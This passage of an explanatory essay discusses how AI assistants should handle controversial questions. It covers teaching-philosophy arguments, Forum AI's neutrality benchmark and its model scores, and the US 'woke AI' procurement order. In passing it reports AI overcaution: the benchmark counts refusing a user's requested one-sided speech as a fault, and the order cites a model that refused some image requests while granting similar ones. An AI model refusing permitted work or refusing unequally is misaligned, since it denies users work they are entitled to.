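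An assistant can at least tell users that its choice to describe both views is itself part of the dispute. Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that students should examine for themselves the dispute over how to frame a question. An answer on abortion could include the short, accurate sentence "Some people on each side deny that this is a question on which reasonable people can differ."

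### The cost of each mistake

An assistant can wrongly treat a contested question as settled, or a settled one as contested. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, stresses the first mistake, since teachers will sometimes misjudge a controversial standard as uncontroversial. Hand stresses the second, and thinks that presenting a well-justified moral standard as a matter of reasonable disagreement is "tantamount to deception".

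In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) separates two arguments Hand gives for the epistemic criterion. One is that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils will learn that beliefs need consensus instead of evidence. The other is that to reliably get pupils to accept a claim that reasonable people reject, a teacher must use something other than evidence, which amounts to indoctrination.

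Tillson rejects both arguments. He answers the one about consensus with a point from Warnick and Smith, that pupils whose teacher withholds an answer may think they are supposed to work it out themselves. He answers the one about indoctrination by saying that a teacher can offer reasons good enough to make a belief reasonable, even if other people can reasonably reject it.

The argument for letting people work out the answer themselves is much weaker for an assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines doesn't expect an exercise and will probably take a two-sided answer to mean that the evidence is divided, as readers of paired comments did in Koehler's experiments on false balance.

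Tillson's own defence of the criterion depends on the stakes. He imagines a heavy smoker whose doctor tells him he has lung cancer, probably caused by smoking. "But nobody told me smoking causes cancer," the man says, and the doctor answers, "You never asked." Tillson thinks that people who know something this important have a duty to spread it, so staying neutral about it would be immoral as well as bad teaching. Vaccine safety clearly meets this standard, because a parent who wrongly believes vaccines cause autism may leave a child unprotected against measles.

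He also wants expert consensus before a teacher promotes a belief, because most teachers only pass on what others have discovered. An assistant is in the same position. But this rule would have kept teachers from promoting Darwin's theory while biologists were still divided, even though Darwin was right. It also can't settle abortion, because the two sides don't agree on who the experts are.

For questions in the middle, Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching. The teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, then asks pupils to consider how it might be wrong. An assistant asked about research on the minimum wage could likewise say which estimates of job losses look best supported and what their critics say. Tillson objects that sustained advocacy can push pupils towards a view whatever the teacher intends. This worry is more serious for an assistant with millions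 of users, but it applies more to recommending a policy than to assessing studies.

### Forum AI's rules for different kinds of question

Forum AI, the company that tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms, has written rules whose first step is to classify the question. *NewsBench*, by Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), and a companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), describe the company's benchmark. Jillian Fisher, who co-wrote both papers, had earlier argued that complete political neutrality is impossible, and the benchmark's passing grade is accordingly called "approximate neutrality".

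The researchers interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information. The experts settled on a flowchart for identifying the type of prompt the user wrote and then applying the standard for that type. The examples below apply the published rules to this section's questions.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Rule or fault |
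|---|---|---|
| Factual | "Do vaccines cause autism?" | Treating weak and strong evidence as equal is a fault |
| Directed | "Write a speech against raising the minimum wage." | Writing the speech is neutral, and refusing is a fault |
| Loaded | "Why are doctors hiding that vaccines cause autism?" | Correct the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should abortion be legal?" | Present the views in a balanced way, without steering |
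| Open-ended | "Is the minimum wage more complicated than people think?" | Talk of nuance needs complex content to back it up |

The companion paper calls the fault in the first row "false equivalence", another name for false balance. Its list of faults also includes unequal attribution, as in "A higher minimum wage lifts families out of poverty, although opponents claim that it costs jobs." OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy has the same fault.

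These rules work well in cases that a single standard handles badly. A one-sided speech is fine if the user asked for one, and a balanced answer is a fault if the evidence isn't balanced. But the result depends largely on how the question is classified. A two-sided answer about vaccines fails if the question counts as factual but is required if it counts as normative. "Should slavery be legal?" has the form of a normative question, so the published rule would call for balance. Forum AI presumably makes an exception, but it keeps the full flowcharts secret, so outsiders can't check which questions it exempts.

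To see whether people could apply the rules consistently, two experts independently marked about 160 answers as neutral or not. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which was above the minimum of 0.67 the researchers had set. An automated judge then marked the same answers. Compared with the experts' final verdicts, it scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, which is lowered by both missed faults and false alarms. When classifying failed answers as leaning left, right or neither way, the experts had an agreement of 0.65 and the judge had an F1 score of 0.79.

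Agreement was far lower, at 0.39, when experts checked whether individual claims were true. Most of those disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most". The experts judging neutrality were following detailed rules, and their higher agreement shows that the rules are clear but doesn't show that they are right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set a different standard.

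The researchers also had to answer Dearden's question about what to do when serious people can't agree. They refer such cases to a larger group of experts, and if that group is still divided, the majority decides. The benchmark records only the verdict, so a case that split the experts looks the same as one on which they were unanimous. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to mark split cases as ambiguous in future.

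Wilde and colleagues used the automated judge to grade four models' answers to 3,135 prompts.

| Model | Answers that passed for neutrality | Direction of the failures that leaned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

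The judge ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier version of one of the models it graded, so Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 deserves more caution than Gemini's. The ratios in the last column cover only failed answers, and most answers from every model passed.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In practice, developers decide which questions their assistants treat as open. OpenAI's Model Spec mixes the teachers' criteria, using evidence to settle factual questions and human rights to settle a few moral ones. The US government also influences these decisions as a buyer of AI models. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

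Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This resembles the epistemic criterion. Under "ideological neutrality", a model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This last rule mostly concerns neutrality of aim, because a slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it would not break the rule.

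The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent:

- An image model, asked for pictures of people such as Vikings, the Pope or the American founders, gave them a different race or sex.
- A model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races.
- A model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even if this were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

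The historical images were inaccurate, and the refusal treated similar requests unequally. The answer about nuclear war was a moral verdict, and the order's objection is that the verdict was absurd. The order evidently treats that question as settled, as OpenAI does. People of almost any political view could accept all three complaints.

But the order goes further than its examples. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and says it includes the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". It names no right-wing dogma. Americans disagree about whether systemic racism explains much about American life, and researchers study parts of that question. Listing the concept as an example of distortion already takes a side on it. Trump's remarks at the signing reinforced that impression.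 Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

The order's text contains good answers to the charge of censorship. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but has an obligation not to buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It treats DEI as only one example of a dogma, and it lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. These answers don't show that the order is neutral, because a customer can be entitled to ask for something partisan.

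The later guidance is worded more even-handedly. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the December memo from the White House budget office, restates the neutrality principle without "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. They can also ask for more, including bias test results and any instructions on how the model responds when information is "subject to individual interpretation". The memo gives no way to tell which questions this covers. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

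The order was still in force in October 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon called compliance mandatory in an October 20 memo and supplied model contract language. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has moved the other way. Its new contract clause became mandatory on October 19, after companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to earlier drafts. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University,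 said the changes show how unworkable the requirement was.

The clause still allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people, and might become a way to exclude whatever an administration calls ideological. Suppose a federal employee asks a model why prison sentences differ by race, and it mentions systemic racism as one explanation among several. An official would have to decide whether that explanation was relevant or ideological, and the clause provides no criteria for deciding.
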